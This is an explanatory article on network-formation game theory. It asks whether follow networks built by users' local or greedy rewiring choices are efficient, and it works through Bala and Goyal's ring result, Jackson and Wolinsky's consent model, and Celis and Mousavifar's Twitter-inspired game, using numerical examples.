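# Do local choices of whom to follow build efficient information networks? Rewiring rules, recommender systems and AI agents

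## Follow networks, rewiring rules and five meanings of efficiency

On Twitter (now X) and similar services, users follow the accounts whose posts they want to see. Together, these choices form a follow network that nobody planned and that largely determines who sees what. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether networks that grow this way spread information well. Their answers differ, partly because they make different assumptions about what users look for in an account, and partly because they mean at least five different things by "well". The question now also involves software that proposes many of the links and AI agents that have started to choose sources for themselves.

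### Links and how users change them

A follow network is directed. If Alice follows Bob, she receives his posts and anything he reposts from others, but her posts need not reach him. Papers differ in which way they draw the arrow between two accounts. In *The Role of Information Diffusion in the Evolution of Social Networks*, Weng, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2013) draw the arrow from the followee (Bob) to the follower (Alice), the direction in which information flows. In *On the Precision of Social and Information Networks*, Bosagh Zadeh, Goel and colleagues draw it from follower to followee. An account's "in-degree" (the number of arrows that arrive at it) therefore counts its followees in the first paper and its followers in the second.

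Two habits shape whom people follow. Homophily is the tendency to link to similar people, as when Alice, a birdwatcher, follows other birdwatchers. Triadic closure means following someone followed by a person you already follow, as when Alice follows Bob, Bob follows Charlie, and Alice then follows Charlie. The two are hard to tell apart in data because Charlie may well be a birdwatcher too. Software can suggest links on the same grounds. *WTF*, by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, describes Twitter's "Who to Follow" service, which suggested accounts based partly on shared interests and common connections and produced millions of new links a day. A learned recommender is a recommendation system trained on behaviour data to choose which accounts or posts a user sees.

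Rewiring means replacing one followee with another, and a rewiring rule determines who is dropped and who is added. In the news-sharing simulation in *Enhancing topology adaptation in information-sharing social networks* (Cimini, Chen and colleagues, 2011), every user has exactly ten followees. Now and then, a user compares a candidate with the followee whose past likes and dislikes agree least with their own, and switches if the candidate agrees more. Game theorists call this move a "swap". *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* (2012) distinguishes games that allow only swaps from games in which players can also add and delete links. If users can only swap, the number of links never changes, so rewiring can neither add unnecessary links nor reduce the total.

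We need a payoff to say that one change is better than another. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*, use a simple one. Everyone starts with information worth V. Each link costs the follower c and gives them all the information the followee has, including what the followee got from others. Someone who follows d people and ends up with the information of N people, including their own, has a payoff of NV − dc. Suppose person 1 follows 2 and 3, person 3 follows 1, and person 2 follows nobody. Their payoffs are 3V − 2c for person 1, V for person 2 and 3V − c for person 3.

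A best response is the set of links that gives a user the highest payoff while everyone else's links stay fixed. If V is larger than c, person 2's best response is a single link to either of the others. Both already hold everything, so a second link would add nothing and lower person 2's payoff by c.

A network is stable when no user can gain by changing their own links. Three people in a ring, each following the next, are stable when V exceeds c, because anyone who cut their one link would lose everyone else's information. For links that need consent, such as friendships, *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) uses a test for pairs. A network passes if nobody would gain by cutting a link and any new link that would benefit one person would harm the other. Following needs no consent, so the one-person test is usually the right one here, though neither test measures how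 good the network is.

### Greedy rules and local rules

"Greedy" and "local" describe different properties of a rewiring rule. A greedy rule makes the best change available now, regardless of how it affects later options. A local rule considers only accounts near the user, such as the followees of followees.

In *Greedy Selfish Network Creation*, Lenzner (2012) studies agents that are greedy but not local. Each agent may add, delete or swap one link at a time, after checking every possible partner in the network. Lenzner limits agents to single changes because the best one is easy to find, whereas finding a true best response in this model is NP-hard and so infeasible in practice for large networks. The triadic-closure strategy that Weng and colleagues fit to their data is local but not greedy, because the user follows a randomly chosen followee of a followee. Cimini and colleagues have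 one rule that is both local and greedy, which picks the most similar user in the neighbourhood, and a "global" rule that is only greedy, because it searches all 3,003 users. Following an account drawn at random from the whole network is neither local nor greedy.

Greedy choices can work surprisingly well for the agent making them. Lenzner considers agents who want few links and short distances to everyone else, so each agent's penalty combines the two. Once no single change helps any agent, each one's penalty is at most three times what its best response would give. This limits how much an agent could still improve by acting alone, but not how far the group's total penalty is above the minimum.

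Local rules vary in how much of the network a user can see. *Locality-based Network Creation Games* (2016) lets each player see everything within a fixed radius and nothing beyond it. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner (2015), in *Network Creation Games*, also limit the view, but let players try out different strategies and keep the best. Allowing trials seems closer to social media, where a user can follow an account for a week and then drop it. In the simulation by Cimini and colleagues, the neighbourhood can include a user's followers as well as followees of followees. The claim that local search reaches "globally optimal" networks depends on that choice and on how optimal is defined.

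### Two meanings of reach

"Follow accounts with high reach" is ambiguous advice. It could mean accounts with high access, which receive information from many other people, directly or through others. Or it could mean accounts with a large audience, meaning that many people receive their posts.

In a network of five accounts, Ana follows nobody, and Ben, Carla and Dan each follow only Ana. Eva follows Ben, Carla and Dan. If everyone reposts whatever they receive, Ana's posts reach all four others, so she has the largest audience, but she receives nothing, so she has the least access. Eva receives everyone else's posts but has no audience. Ben, Carla and Dan each have access to one account, Ana, and an audience of one, Eva. A newcomer who can follow only one account would get one account's information by following Ana and all five accounts' information by following Eva.

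By "well-connected people", Bala and Goyal mean people with access, who have collected information from many sources, so one link to such a person can replace many. Preferential attachment is the older idea that people prefer to link to accounts that already have many links, which in a follow network usually means accounts with a large audience. Weng and colleagues object that it assumes everyone knows how connected everyone else is. They add that copying rules such as triadic closure approximate it using only local knowledge. An account with many followers appears on many people's followee lists, so a user who browses those lists often sees it. A local rule can therefore favour large audiences without anyone intending it. It does not help the newcomer find Eva, the account the newcomer ought to find, because she has no followers and so appears on nobody's list.

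### Five measures

A network is efficient if it scores highest on some measure for the whole population, so "efficient" means little without a specified measure.

Economists mostly use net value, which is the value of all the information everyone receives minus the cost of all the links. In Bala and Goyal's model this is the sum of NV − dc over all users. Jackson also discusses a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, which a network meets if no other network would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In one variant of net value, information loses value as it travels, so after k links it is worth only δᵏV, where δ is between 0 and 1.

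Net value in this form treats all information as equally welcome, whereas precision is the share of what people receive that they like or care about. Recall is the share of interested people whom an item reaches or, for a single user, the share of their interests that the feed covers. Bosagh Zadeh and colleagues define both measures by topic. Suppose a user cares about chess, jazz, cycling and cooking, and the accounts they follow post about chess, jazz and football. Two of the three topics they receive interest them, so precision is 2/3, and two of their four interests are covered, so recall is 1/2.

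Precision and recall can differ widely. If ten people would enjoy a chess puzzle and it reaches only two of them, precision is 100% but recall is 20%. If it reaches twenty people, including eight of the ten, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 40%. Cimini and colleagues prioritize avoiding unwanted items, arguing that these upset users while missed items do not. That priority is reasonable for a news app but not for a flood warning.

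Babaei, Grabowicz and colleagues (2016), in *On the Efficiency of the Information Networks in Social Media*, ask how cheaply a user gets the information they already get. They hold the set of items fixed and look for a better set of followees, with three notions of better:

- Link efficiency is the smallest number of accounts that would supply the same items, divided by the number the user follows. If three accounts could do the work of five, it is 3/5.
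- In-flow efficiency compares volumes of posts. If the leanest set of accounts would send 30 posts where the present followees send 60, it is 0.5.
- Delay efficiency is 1/(1 + D), where D is the average number of days between an item's first appearance anywhere on the service and its first mention by one of the user's followees. Thirteen items with delays that add up to 30 days give 1/(1 + 30/13), or about 0.30.

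In Twitter data from 2009, improving one of these usually made the other two worse. Someone who follows a single account and hears very little can still score a perfect 1 for link efficiency, because the score takes the information the user receives as given, whether or not it is enough. The term also has no standard meaning. Weng and colleagues call a link efficient when many posts per unit of time pass through it, so a followee who posts all day can raise efficiency in their sense while lowering in-flow efficiency.

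The last measure, accuracy, is how close people's beliefs end up to the truth. Suppose n people make independent, unbiased and equally reliable guesses of a quantity. If everyone hears every guess and takes the average, the expected squared error is 1/n that of a single guess. If everyone instead copies one prominent account, the error stays that of a single guess, even if the network spreads information quickly, takes little effort to maintain and pleases its members.

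### A ring and a hub

Two networks of ten accounts show how much the choice of efficiency measure matters. In the ring, each account follows the next, and the last follows the first. In the hub with spokes, one central account follows the other nine, and all nine follow it. Every account reposts everything it receives, so every post eventually reaches everyone in both networks. Let V be 1 and c be 0.5. To calculate delays, assume that an account's own posts reach its followers at once and that each repost adds a day.

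| | Ring | Hub with nine spokes |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 10 | 18 |
| Net value, no loss in passing on | 95 | 91 |
| Net value, 2% loss per link travelled | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Average delay | 4 days | 0.8 days |
| Delay efficiency | 0.20 for everyone | 0.53 for a spoke, 1 for the hub |

Without losses, the ring has a higher net value than the hub because it delivers the same information with eight fewer links. It does much worse on delay, since news may have to pass through eight other accounts before it arrives. A small loss per link reverses the ranking on net value. At 1% the ring is still ahead, 90.6 to 89.4, but at 2% the hub is ahead. A finding that the ring is efficient therefore depends heavily on the assumption that accounts pass information on without loss.

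Both networks are stable when there are no losses, so stability does not distinguish between them. Economists often measure this kind of gap with the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the worst stable network with the best possible one. Here no stable network has more links than the hub, so the ratio of best to worst is 95/91, or about 1.04. Papers differ on which network's value goes in the numerator, and many compare costs instead of net values.

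Individual choice can miss the best network because a link often benefits people who have no say in it. If V stays at 1 and the cost of a link rises to 1.5, the hub's link to any one spoke brings the hub 1 and costs it 1.5, so a self-interested hub cuts it. But that link also carried the spoke's information to the eight other spokes, so cutting it saves 1.5 and loses benefits worth 9. Economists call the 8 that went to the other spokes an external benefit. Jackson describes the centre of a star as bearing much of the cost and doing a great deal for others without compensation. Link efficiency also ignores this benefit, since it is calculated for each user separately and takes everyone else's posts as given. Any one spoke reposts everything, so the hub could apparently replace its nine followees with one, and it scores only 1/9. If it did replace them, eight accounts would lose their only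 way of being heard. The conflict doesn't arise in the ring, because each link brings its owner the information of all nine others and is worth keeping for that alone. Bala and Goyal prove that, when c is below V, self-interested choices lead to the ring.

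## Bala and Goyal's model: following the best-informed account

Bala and Goyal's theorem about the ring is the strongest positive result on whether people who choose their own sources end up with an efficient network. A network is efficient here if it has the highest net value, where each user gains V for each person whose information they hold and loses c for each account they follow. Reposting loses no information, so following someone brings a user everything that person has gathered.

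Following one well-informed account therefore gives a higher payoff than following many separate sources. If V = 1 and c = 0.5, a newcomer who follows nine people separately gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If one of the nine already hears the other eight, the newcomer can follow that person alone and get 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The newcomer then has all of this information too, so the next person can follow either of them with the same result. The theorem depends on the fact that anyone who follows a well-informed account becomes equally well informed.

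### How selfish moves lead to the ring

In each period, each user either keeps their current links, which Bala and Goyal call inertia, or switches to a best response to the previous period's network. When several best responses tie, the user picks one at random. Users don't look ahead or coordinate. If c is below V, this process reaches a ring with probability one from any starting network of three or more users, and then stays there.

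The ring is also the only efficient network. For everyone to hear everyone, each of the n users must follow at least one account, so the network needs at least n links. With exactly n links, each user follows exactly one account. Everyone then hears everyone only if the chain of followed accounts passes through all n users before returning to its start, which makes the network a ring. For five users with V = 1 and c = 0.5, the ring is worth 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, while a hub with four spokes needs eight links and is worth 25 − 4 = 21.

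The five accounts from the earlier example of reach can show how the process gets there. Ana follows nobody. Ben, Carla and Dan each follow only Ana, and Eva follows Ben, Carla and Dan. Suppose that one person at a time chooses whom to follow, while the others' choices stay fixed.

| Move | Mover's payoff | Links afterwards | Net value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | – | 6 | 9 |
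| Ana follows Eva | 1 → 4.5 | 7 | 21.5 |
| Carla swaps Ana for Ben | 4.5 → 4.5 | 7 | 21.5 |
| Dan swaps Ana for Carla | 4.5 → 4.5 | 7 | 21.5 |
| Eva drops Ben and Carla | 3.5 → 4.5 | 5 | 22.5 |

Ana's move gets her everyone's information for one link, and because Ben, Carla and Dan follow her, they get it too. Carla and Dan then each swap one link for another, which leaves them exactly as well off as before. Their swaps put Dan at the end of a line: he hears Carla, who hears Ben, who hears Ana. Eva can now get everything from Dan alone, so she drops her other two links and closes the ring.

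Bala and Goyal prove that a sequence like this exists from every network. One user follows enough accounts to hear everyone, as Eva does here. The others line up behind that user one by one, beginning with those who follow nobody else, and the user then keeps only the link to the end of the line. The chance that the right people move in the right order may be tiny, but it is above zero from every network, so the process eventually reaches the ring. It stops there because each member's current link is their only best response.

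The middle rows of the table show a weakness in the result. After Ana's move, nobody can gain by changing links, so the seven-link network is stable. If Carla and Dan moved only when they stood to gain, the network would stay at 21.5. The theorem assumes that people sometimes switch links without gaining anything.

### Other stable networks and the speed of the process

Stability alone predicts very little in this model. When c is below V, a network is stable if everyone hears everyone and removing any single link would stop someone from doing so. Bala and Goyal count 5 such networks for three people, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six. Only 24 of the 1,069 five-person networks are rings, which differ only in the order of the people. If everyone chose their links only once, there would be no reason to expect one of these rings.

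When people repeatedly choose whom to follow, the network settles into the ring, and small groups get there quickly. Seven people can form 2⁴² networks, about four trillion. Bala and Goyal started simulations from randomly chosen networks and averaged the results over 2,000 runs. When each person updated with probability 0.4 per period, the group reached the ring in fewer than 40 periods on average. It took longer at very low updating rates because little changed from one period to the next. It also took longer at very high rates because too many people changed their links at once and undid each other's plans.

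However, the ring is only slightly better than other stable networks. A stable network has at most 2(n − 1) links, the number in the hub with spokes, so the ring saves at most n − 2 links. With 1,000 users and c = 0.5, that saving is at most 499 out of a total value of almost a million. Nearly all the value comes from everyone hearing everyone, which happens in every stable network as long as c is below V.

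### What users have to know

On a real service, Ana could not have found Eva by browsing lists of followees, since Eva appears on none of them. To make her move, Ana would have to know about Eva, whom Eva follows, and whom those people follow in turn. Bala and Goyal's users know the whole network in every period, so their rule is greedy but not local.

With a complete map, the calculation is easy when c is below V. A user sets aside their own links, finds every account (or group of accounts that all hear each other) that nobody outside the group follows, and follows one member of each. *Local Dynamics in Network Formation* (Derks, Kuipers and colleagues, 2008) proves that finding a best response is NP-hard in a richer version of the game, although the best single-link change is easy to compute.

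Limited sight matters less if only direct contacts have value. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016) models that case and finds that how far people can see makes no difference when their choices involve little randomness. The networks that form are highly centralised, unlike a ring. But in that model an account's value doesn't depend on a long chain of other people's links, whereas Ana needs to know about such a chain to judge Eva's value.

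People can also fail to build the ring when they can see the whole network. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), groups of 10 and 50 people played the game for money in continuous time. Each person whose information a player received was worth 10 points, and each link cost 20 points in groups of 10 and 100 points in groups of 50. The screen showed every link in the network and highlighted the people whose information the player was receiving. Over the last 30 seconds of play, groups of 10 earned 91% of what they would have earned in a perfect ring, while groups of 50 earned 37%.

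At the end of play, 80% of players in the large groups had links that were a best response, compared with 86% in the small groups. When Choi and colleagues simulated best responders starting from the networks that players had built in the first minute, the result was always a ring. The real groups of 50 had about 1.2 links per person, more than enough for a ring, yet the median player received information from only 59% of the others. Choi and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of their moves, players in these groups linked to the person with the most links, whether or not doing so benefited them. Players in groups of 10 hardly ever did this. It is generally a mistake in this game, because the value of a link depends on how much information the followed player can access, not on how many links that player has.

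One such mistake can destroy almost half of the information people receive in a ring. If one member of a ring of 50 stops following anyone, the ring becomes a line in which the first person hears 50 people (counting themselves), the next hears 49, and so on down to 1, so the total falls from 2,500 to 1,275. In a hub with 49 spokes, a spoke that stops following the hub loses the other 49 people's information, but nobody else loses any. Net value doesn't penalize the ring for this fragility because it is calculated as though everyone will keep their links.

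### Moving at once, and links that cost more than one person's news

The theorem fails without inertia. Suppose accounts 1 and 2 each follow both 3 and 4, while 3 and 4 follow each other. Account 1 can do better by following only 2, who hears 3 and 4, and account 2 can likewise follow only 1. Accounts 3 and 4 each need to follow both 1 and 2, because nobody else does. If all four switch at once, 3 and 4 follow both 1 and 2, while 1 and 2 follow each other. This is the original pattern with the roles exchanged, so the next round of best responses restores it. The four alternate between these patterns forever, and nobody ever hears everyone. With V = 1 and c = 0.5, the net value is 7 in every period, half of what a ring of four would give. If people sometimes skip a turn, as Bala and Goyal assume, they eventually leave this cycle.

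A more serious limit appears when c exceeds V, so that a link to someone who hears nobody else isn't worth having. The ring remains the efficient network until c reaches (n − 1)V, but a network with no links is also stable. Bala and Goyal prove that the process ends in one of these two networks.

Which one can depend on the order in which people move. Take a hub with two spokes, A and B, where V = 1 and c = 1.5. The hub pays 3 for its two links and has a payoff of 0, while each spoke has a payoff of 1.5. If A moves first, it may replace its link to the hub with a link to B at no loss. The hub can then hear everyone through A, so it drops B, and all three are in a ring. If the hub moves first, it cuts both links, because each brings 1 and costs 1.5. If A moves next, it does best to switch from the hub to B, who still follows the hub. If the hub then moves again, it follows A, which completes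 a ring. But if B moves before the hub does, it drops the hub, because the hub now hears nobody. If A then drops B, no links are left.

In Bala and Goyal's simulations with c between V and 2V, the empty network came up only once or twice in 2,000 runs with four people, and never with five, six or seven. But these runs started from networks drawn at random from all possible ones, in which the average person follows about half of the others. Runs that start with fewer links are more likely to end with none. Choi and colleagues simulated 50 people with c at ten times V. When people began with one followee each on average, spread evenly at random, 15% of runs ended with no links. With an average of 1.5 or more, none did. A new service on which nobody follows anyone would stay that way, even if a ring would make every member much better off.

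### Losses along the way

The ring's efficiency depends most on the assumption that information keeps its full value however many times it is reposted. If it instead lost 10% of its value at every link, it would be worth 0.9ᵏ after k links. In a ring of 1,000 people, each member would then receive 0.9 from the account they follow, 0.81 from the next, 0.729 from the one after that, and about 9 in total. Adding more members would hardly change this total, which can never exceed 9.

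In a hub with 999 spokes, each spoke receives 0.9 from the hub and 0.81 from each of the other 998 spokes, about 809 in all. The hub receives 0.9 from each spoke, about 899 in all. With c = 0.5, and counting everyone's own information, the total net value is about 9,500 for the ring and 809,000 for the hub. Without losses, the two totals were within 0.05% of each other.

Self-interested members would not keep to the long ring anyway. A member who also followed the account halfway round would receive almost 9 more units, so everyone would want a second link unless c was close to 9 times V, and with c that high even the first link would barely be worth keeping.

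Self-interest keeps the hub in place only if the hub itself gains enough from following each spoke. A spoke follows only the hub, so by following it the hub gains one person's information, worth δV, where δ is the share that survives one link. The hub therefore keeps following the spokes only if c is below δV, which is 0.9 here. The same link is worth about 809 when the other spokes' gains are included, so if c is between 0.9 and 809, the hub would cut the link even though keeping it would be better for the group as a whole. The hub also loses its role if c is below 0.09, the difference in value between getting someone's information directly and getting it through the hub. Spokes then prefer to follow each other directly, and everyone ends up following everyone.

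Bala and Goyal could prove much less about this variant. With four people, the process ends in a ring or a hub with spokes if c/V lies between δ − δ³ and δ, and in a ring or no links at all if c/V lies above δ but below δ + δ² + δ³. Between δ − δ² and δ − δ³, it may never settle, because people keep building a ring and someone always prefers adding a second link to getting news third-hand. For larger groups, they relied on simulations of more than 2,000 combinations of c/V and δ for each group size. The process settled in every case with three people, but in 76% of cases with nine. When c/V was above δ, the networks that lasted tended to be rings, or small rings with links between them.

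The published version, *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000), therefore makes a more cautious claim. People still reach a stable network quickly in a variety of circumstances, but it may be a ring, a hub with spokes or some generalisation of these, and it is efficient "in many cases".

In practice, the size of the losses depends on what people pass on. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* cites studies of patents in which the chance that knowledge flowed between two people was small or almost nil when they were more than two links apart. A repost is an exact copy, so on a follow network the loss would come mainly from accounts that repost only some of what they receive. If each account reposts nine items in ten, the figures above for the ring and the hub still hold on average, except that nothing is lost on the first link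 because the follower gets the original post. Ranked feeds add to the loss by showing users only part of what the accounts they follow post.

The hub equilibrium in *Core and periphery in networks* doesn't apply to follow networks, because it requires benefits to travel in both directions along a link. In that model, benefits fade with distance and each additional benefit is worth less. The only equilibrium is a hub that maintains no links while every spoke maintains one to it, and the hub earns the most. On a follow network, a hub that follows nobody receives no information from others, so its followers get only the hub's own information.

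### Different users and different ways to pay

The ring doesn't depend on the exact payoff formula. Larrosa and Tohmé (2026), in *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs*, restate the theorems from 2000 for any payoff that rises with the number of people heard and falls with the number of links. If following some number of accounts that themselves follow nobody is better than following no one, the ring is the only network in which anyone who changed whom they follow would be worse off. This holds even if the tenth person's news is worth less than the first person's.

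Differences between people make a stable network harder to guarantee. Derks and Tennekes (2008), in *A note on the existence of Nash networks in one-way flow models*, give a short proof that one exists even if some people's information is worth more than others', provided that each user spends the same effort on every link. *Existence of Nash Networks in One-Way Flow Models* covers cases where the effort also depends on whom one follows, and whether any stable network exists then depends heavily on how much effort the links take. On a real service, the effort probably does vary by account, since one that posts a hundred times a day takes more attention than one that posts weekly. The ring makes this problem worse because, with 1,000 members, each account would have to repost material from nearly everyone else, yet in the model following it takes no more effort than following someone who passes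 on nothing.

In Larrosa and Tohmé's own model, users pay one unit for every link along the routes that bring them information, including links that other people made, as if each step between websites carried a small fee. Everyone's information is worth more than one unit, though the amounts may differ. Rings are again the only stable networks in which any change would leave the person making it worse off, and they are efficient. But a hub now does as well as a ring. With three people whose information is worth 2 each, everyone in a ring or in a hub with two spokes holds information worth 6 and pays for two links, for a payoff of 4. The two networks tie for any number of people, because each person pays for n − 1 links in both. The ring's higher net value in the original model therefore comes from charging people only for the links they make themselves.

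*From bilateral two-way to unilateral one-way flow link-formation* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2016) connects Bala and Goyal's model to games in which links need mutual consent. In the paper, a link carries information without loss if both people invest in it, but loses some if only one does.

### Access without audience

Users in this model choose an account for the information it gives them access to and ignore how many followers it has. Ana, for example, chose to follow Eva, the only account with no followers. In the finished ring, everyone follows exactly one account and has exactly one follower. No account becomes prominent, because whoever follows a well-informed account becomes just as good a source. The next user then has no reason to prefer the original.

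Even a slight preference for popular accounts would stop this. After Ana's first move, Ben, Carla and Dan all follow her, and each of them could get everyone's information from any of the other four accounts. If they settle ties by choosing the account with the most followers, all three choose Ana, who has three followers while everyone else has one. Carla and Dan then never make the swaps that let Eva drop her extra links, and the network stays at seven links permanently. With five people and no losses, this reduces net value by 1 unit out of 22.5. With losses, the preference could even help, because having many people follow one account keeps routes short, provided that the popular account keeps following people who have information to pass on.

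## Games in which stable networks are wasteful

In Bala and Goyal's game, a player can follow someone without that person's consent, the link reduces only the follower's payoff, and information can pass through any number of accounts without loss. The ring theorem also requires that a link reduce the follower's payoff by less than one person's information adds to it. In games that change these assumptions, players can settle on networks that deliver far less than the best one, and in some they can settle on no links at all.

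### When both people must agree and pay

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, study links that work like friendships. Both people must agree to a link, either can end it, and each pays c to keep it. Information travels both ways, so access and audience are the same thing here. It also fades, with a share δ of its value surviving each link. Person i's payoff is

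uᵢ = Σⱼ δ^t(i,j) − c·dᵢ

where t(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path between i and j, and dᵢ is the number of links i has. People whom i cannot reach add nothing. Which network is efficient depends on the cost of a link.

| Efficient network | Cost of a link to each side | With n = 10 and δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: everyone linked to everyone | below δ − δ² | below 0.25 |
| Star: one centre linked to everyone else | from δ − δ² to δ + (n − 2)δ²/2 | 0.25 to 1.5 |
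| No links | above δ + (n − 2)δ²/2 | above 1.5 |

When link costs are very low, every two-step connection is worth replacing with a direct one, which gains each side δ − δ². At intermediate costs, the star is most efficient because it connects everyone with the fewest possible links and leaves no two people more than two steps apart.

In a star of ten people with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.75, each of the nine outer members gets 0.5 from the centre and 0.25 from each of the eight others, and loses 0.75 for their link, for a payoff of 1.75. The centre gets 0.5 from each of nine people and loses 0.75 for each link, for a payoff of −2.25. The star's total payoff is 9 × 1.75 − 2.25 = 13.5, more than that of any other network, but the centre gains 0.25 with every link it cuts. Once it has cut all nine, everyone has a payoff of 0. Nobody will then form a new link, because each of the two people would gain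 0.5 and lose 0.75.

Besides the empty network, a ring of eight people with the other two left out is also stable at these values, and is worth 2.5. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that whenever c is above δ, everyone in a stable network has either no links or at least two. A person with a single link would bring their contact only δ, so the contact would drop them. Any stable network with links therefore has more than it needs to connect the same people. A star of the same eight people would need seven links instead of eight and would be worth 7.

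The outcome is worse still with four people, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. In a line of four, the two end members would each get 0.275 and the two middle members 0.05, so everyone would be better off than with no links. But a middle member gains by dropping the neighbour at the end, because that link provides a benefit of 0.5 and c is 0.6. In the remaining line of three, the middle member has a negative payoff and cuts a link too, and then the last link is cut. Jackson shows that the empty network is the only stable one in this case, so stability fails to meet even the weaker Pareto standard.

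If each outer member of the ten-person star paid the centre 0.5, the centre would earn 2.25 and the others 1.25 each, and the star would be stable. But Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for sharing value can keep an efficient network stable in every case if it treats people in identical positions alike and keeps each separate group's value within the group. Jackson illustrates this with three people whose network is worth 1 with one link, 13/12 with two and 1 with three. To keep the efficient two-link network stable, the middle person needs at least 1/2, which is what they would get in a one-link network. The other two need at least 1/3 each, which is what they would get if they linked to each other to form a triangle. Together they need 14/12, more than the 13/12 available. Splitting the whole network's value equally among everyone would solve the problem, but productive groups would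 then subsidise others and might prefer to leave.

Follow networks avoid part of the difficulty, since a popular account doesn't have to pay for its followers, only for the accounts it follows.

### A stable star that rarely forms

When c lies between δ − δ² and δ, the star is both efficient and stable, because the centre now gains from every link. Watts (2001), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, asks whether people who start with no links would form the star. Pairs of people meet at random, one pair at a time, and add or cut the link between them if that serves their immediate interests. Jackson reports that the chance of this process ending in a star falls towards zero as the population grows.

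To see why, suppose there are four people, and Ruth and Sam meet first and link. Of the five other pairs, four include Ruth or Sam. If one of those four pairs meets next, three people form a small star. Say Ruth is its centre. The fourth person will link to whichever of the three they meet first, and only a link to Ruth completes the star. The chance of a star is therefore 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, or about 27%, whereas with three people it was certain. In every other case, the four people end up in a line or a ring.

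In a population of 1,000, there is a 99.6% chance that the second meeting involves two people who weren't in the first. They link, so the network starts as two separate pairs instead of forming around one centre. *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents* (2015), which builds on Watts's process, also attributes the outcome to which pairs meet early.

However, failing to reach the star does not always lose much value. With four people, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the star is worth 2.1 and the line 1.85. The result concerns only the chance of reaching the star and does not show how much worse the alternatives are in a large population.

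People may also want the central position for its own sake. In *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception* (Cabau and Tenev, 2026), links cost nothing, and people care only about being the sole connection between others. Each person sees the network only up to a fixed number of links away, and their payoff is their share of all such go-between roles in that part. The centre of a star gets the highest possible payoff, 1, and has no reason to move. But the centres of two separate stars will refuse to link to each other, because each would gain a rival, so no information passes between the two groups. If everyone could see the whole network, every stable network would be connected.

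### A game modelled on Twitter

Celis and Mousavifar (2017), in *A Model for Information Networks*, return to links that one person can make alone. A user gains 1 for every other user within k links, gains nothing for users farther away, and loses c for each link they make. Without the distance limit, the game is the same as Bala and Goyal's except for how users change their links.

In the paper, users make "speaking" links in order to be heard, so the payoff measures audience. Unlike creators who compete for limited attention, these users can gain audience without reducing anyone else's. On Twitter, however, the follower makes the link. The examples below therefore treat each link as a follow, so the payoff measures access to what others say, and the mathematics stays the same.

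The distance limit changes which network is best. Suppose each of 26 users gains 1 for every other user within ten steps and loses 2 for every link they form. In a ring, each user hears only ten others, so the total is 26 × (10 − 2) = 208. A hub with 25 spokes lets everyone hear everyone, but it needs 50 links, so the total is 550. Celis and Mousavifar show that a "flower", made of five small rings that share one account, does better. It connects everyone within ten steps using only 30 links, for a total of 590.

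The flower is also stable. Its centre makes five links at a cost of 2 each, and it has no reason to cut any because each link brings in five people. The hub in the 50-link network would cut all its links, because each has the same cost but brings in only one person. The centre of the flower still earns less than the others, with 15 compared to their 23. Networks in which everyone earns the same are harder to sustain. For the best ones they found, Celis and Mousavifar could prove stability only up to a link cost of 1.

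The game is hard to analyse because one user's link can either raise or lower the value of another's. Suppose links cost 3 and Ian follows nobody. Kay won't follow him, since he brings her only one person's information. If Ian then follows someone in a ring of five, following him brings Kay six people's information for the same cost, so the two links are complements. Suppose instead that Ian belongs to one ring of five, and that Kay follows both him and a member of a second ring. If Ian starts following someone in the second ring, Kay gets all of that ring's information through him and can drop her other link, so the links are substitutes. Game theorists have standard methods for games in which choices always reinforce each other or always replace each other, but these methods don't apply to games that mix the two.

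### Many shapes can be stable

Celis and Mousavifar also let users care about only some of the others, and with that addition the game can reproduce several patterns that researchers have seen on Twitter:

- Community clusters are groups of small or medium size, some of them linked to one another. They can be stable when users care about particular communities.
- Broadcast networks connect most people through a central account, such as a news outlet. They can be stable when nearly everyone wants to reach nearly everyone and distance doesn't matter.
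- Polarised crowds are two large groups with almost no links between them. They can be stable when each user cares only about their own side and information can travel far.

A polarised crowd is stable because a link to the other side costs c and brings the user nothing they value. For the same reason, the crowd isn't wasteful by this measure, which counts only what users value. It might well be wasteful by a measure based on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

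An observer who uses people's links to infer what they want can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, all users care only about their own side, and information is useful up to at least six links away. One stable network has links within each side. Another has links between the sides, because users can reach people on their own side through the other side. If information is useful only up to three links away and each link costs more than 1, only the first network remains stable.

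These examples prove that each pattern is possible under suitable assumptions, but they don't show how often any of them would arise. The game is also difficult to refute because it permits so many outcomes, and Celis and Mousavifar did not compare it with data.

### When changes stop

Each round of Celis and Mousavifar's process considers one possible link, chosen at random. The user who controls that link adds it if it's missing or deletes it if it exists, but only when the change raises their own payoff. The main theorem is that, for one-sided links without a distance limit, the process eventually leads from any starting network to one in which no single addition or deletion helps anyone. The proof resembles Bala and Goyal's, except that every change on the way to that final network raises the payoff of the user who makes it.

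The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, but the authors conjecture that it is fast. Whether the process also settles when distance is limited is an open question. An earlier version of the paper, Celis and Mousavifar (2015), *A Model for Social Network Formation*, notes that the result doesn't naturally extend to users who revise all their links at once.

The restriction to single additions and deletions matters because it rules out swaps. Suppose each link costs 3, five users form a ring, and two outsiders, Uma and Bo, each follow a member of it. Each ring member has a payoff of 1 and each outsider 2, for a total of 9. No single addition helps, because nobody would gain more than one person's information, and no single deletion helps either, so Celis and Mousavifar's process would stop there. Yet the ring member who follows the same account as Uma could follow Uma instead and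 hear one more person without adding a link. A similar swap would bring in Bo, and the resulting ring of seven would have a total payoff of 21. This example contradicts Celis and Mousavifar's statement that a network is fully stable whenever no single addition or deletion helps.

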